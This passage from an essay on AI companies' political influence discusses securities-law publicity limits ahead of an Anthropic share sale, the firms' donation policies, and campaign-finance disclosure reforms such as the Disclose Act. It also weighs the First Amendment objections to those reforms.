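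The rules are stricter when a company is preparing to sell shares, because US securities law restricts publicity that could stir up demand before investors can read the prospectus. Anthropic confidentially filed a draft registration statement in June, according to a press release carried by Eagle Country about a copyright suit against the company. In 2004 Marc Benioff let a reporter follow him around shortly before Salesforce's share sale, and regulators made the company postpone it. The same year Google had to add a Playboy interview with its founders to its prospectus.

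Arguing for an AI law does not normally count as offering shares, but saying in the same interview that the company's next model will transform medicine comes closer. Lawyers will probably want executives to say less about their products, and anything executives say about danger has to be consistent with the risks listed in the prospectus. Because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, the company has a strong reason, which no lobbying law provides, to make its public warnings match its private assessments.

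### The companies' own rules

Anthropic bars the use of its donations in elections, the clearest rule any AI company has placed on its own political money. Transformer noted that OpenAI presents itself as staying out of the midterms, and the company has also disowned outside political groups. Neither company's position covers its leaders' personal money, so Amodei and Greg Brockman could still give to rival super PAC networks.

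The ban on contributions from federal contractors applies to the company that holds the contract but not to its officers, which gives executives a further reason to donate as individuals. The ban does not cover state elections, where Meta has put its corporate money.

Companies could adopt stricter rules, but perhaps not as strict as their staff would like. California law bars employers from making rules that forbid employees to take part in politics, so OpenAI could not easily have prohibited Brockman's gift. It could ask senior executives to tell colleagues about large donations before the press does. It could also publish its payments to trade associations and nonprofits, along with the positions it asked them to take. But a company can drop a voluntary rule when an important election approaches.

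### Would reform help?

Campaign Legal Center proposes tougher disclosure rules, better enforcement of the ban on coordination between super PACs and candidates, and an end to the legal framework that allows unlimited spending. The disclosure rules are the easiest of these to defend. The Disclose Act would make groups that spend on federal campaigns name their major donors, and the Honest Ads Act would extend campaign finance rules to online adverts, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The Disclose Act would also ban setting up a corporation to conceal election donations by foreign nationals (U.S. Senate, 2026).

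These bills would have revealed the donors behind Public First Action's $5.5 million, but little new about Leading the Future's largest donors, whose names were public from the start. To reveal Summit Ridge's and Lantern's subcontractors, the FEC would need to adopt a separate, broader reporting rule, which Campaign Legal Center requested in 2021, and it would need enough commissioners to do so.

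Passing the Disclose Act would be hard even in the new Congress. Republicans have blocked earlier versions in the Senate, and the Democrats will have 56 seats there in January, four fewer than they need to overcome a filibuster.

Opponents object that disclosure frightens people out of politics. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the First Amendment broadly protects anonymous political speech and that courts have been sceptical of disclosure rules that discourage it. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors. The concern is real in AI, where an engineer who gave to a group fighting the employer's president might well want to stay anonymous. Campaign Legal Center suggests that the vendors behind the Delaware companies were hiding from angry politicians,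 in which case they would have had the same fear.

But the objection is weaker for large election donors. In *Citizens United* (2010), the case that freed corporations to spend on elections, the Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold disclosure of political spenders' donors. A high threshold would also protect the engineer. Earlier versions of the Disclose Act applied to donors of $10,000 or more, and few employees would give that much.

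The objection is strongest against limits on spending, which would require the Supreme Court to overturn its precedents or the country to amend its constitution. Reversing *Citizens United* alone would not be enough, because that case concerned corporations. The court protected spending by individuals in *Buckley v. Valeo* in 1976, so Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz could still buy as many adverts as they liked in their own names.

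None of these proposals would reveal the dinner with the president. Congress could lower the 20% threshold, or require companies to report any private contact about policy between their chief executive and a senior official. In 1954, the Supreme Court upheld disclosure requirements for paid lobbyists who approach members of Congress directly, so a narrow rule of this kind would have a good chance of surviving a court challenge.

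Putting the duty to disclose on officials would be simpler. Senior European Commission officials already publish their meetings with lobbyists. An American version would take a few lines on a website, and the free speech objection would hardly apply, because the government would be disclosing its own calendar. Presidents would object, since they like to choose which guests the public hears about.
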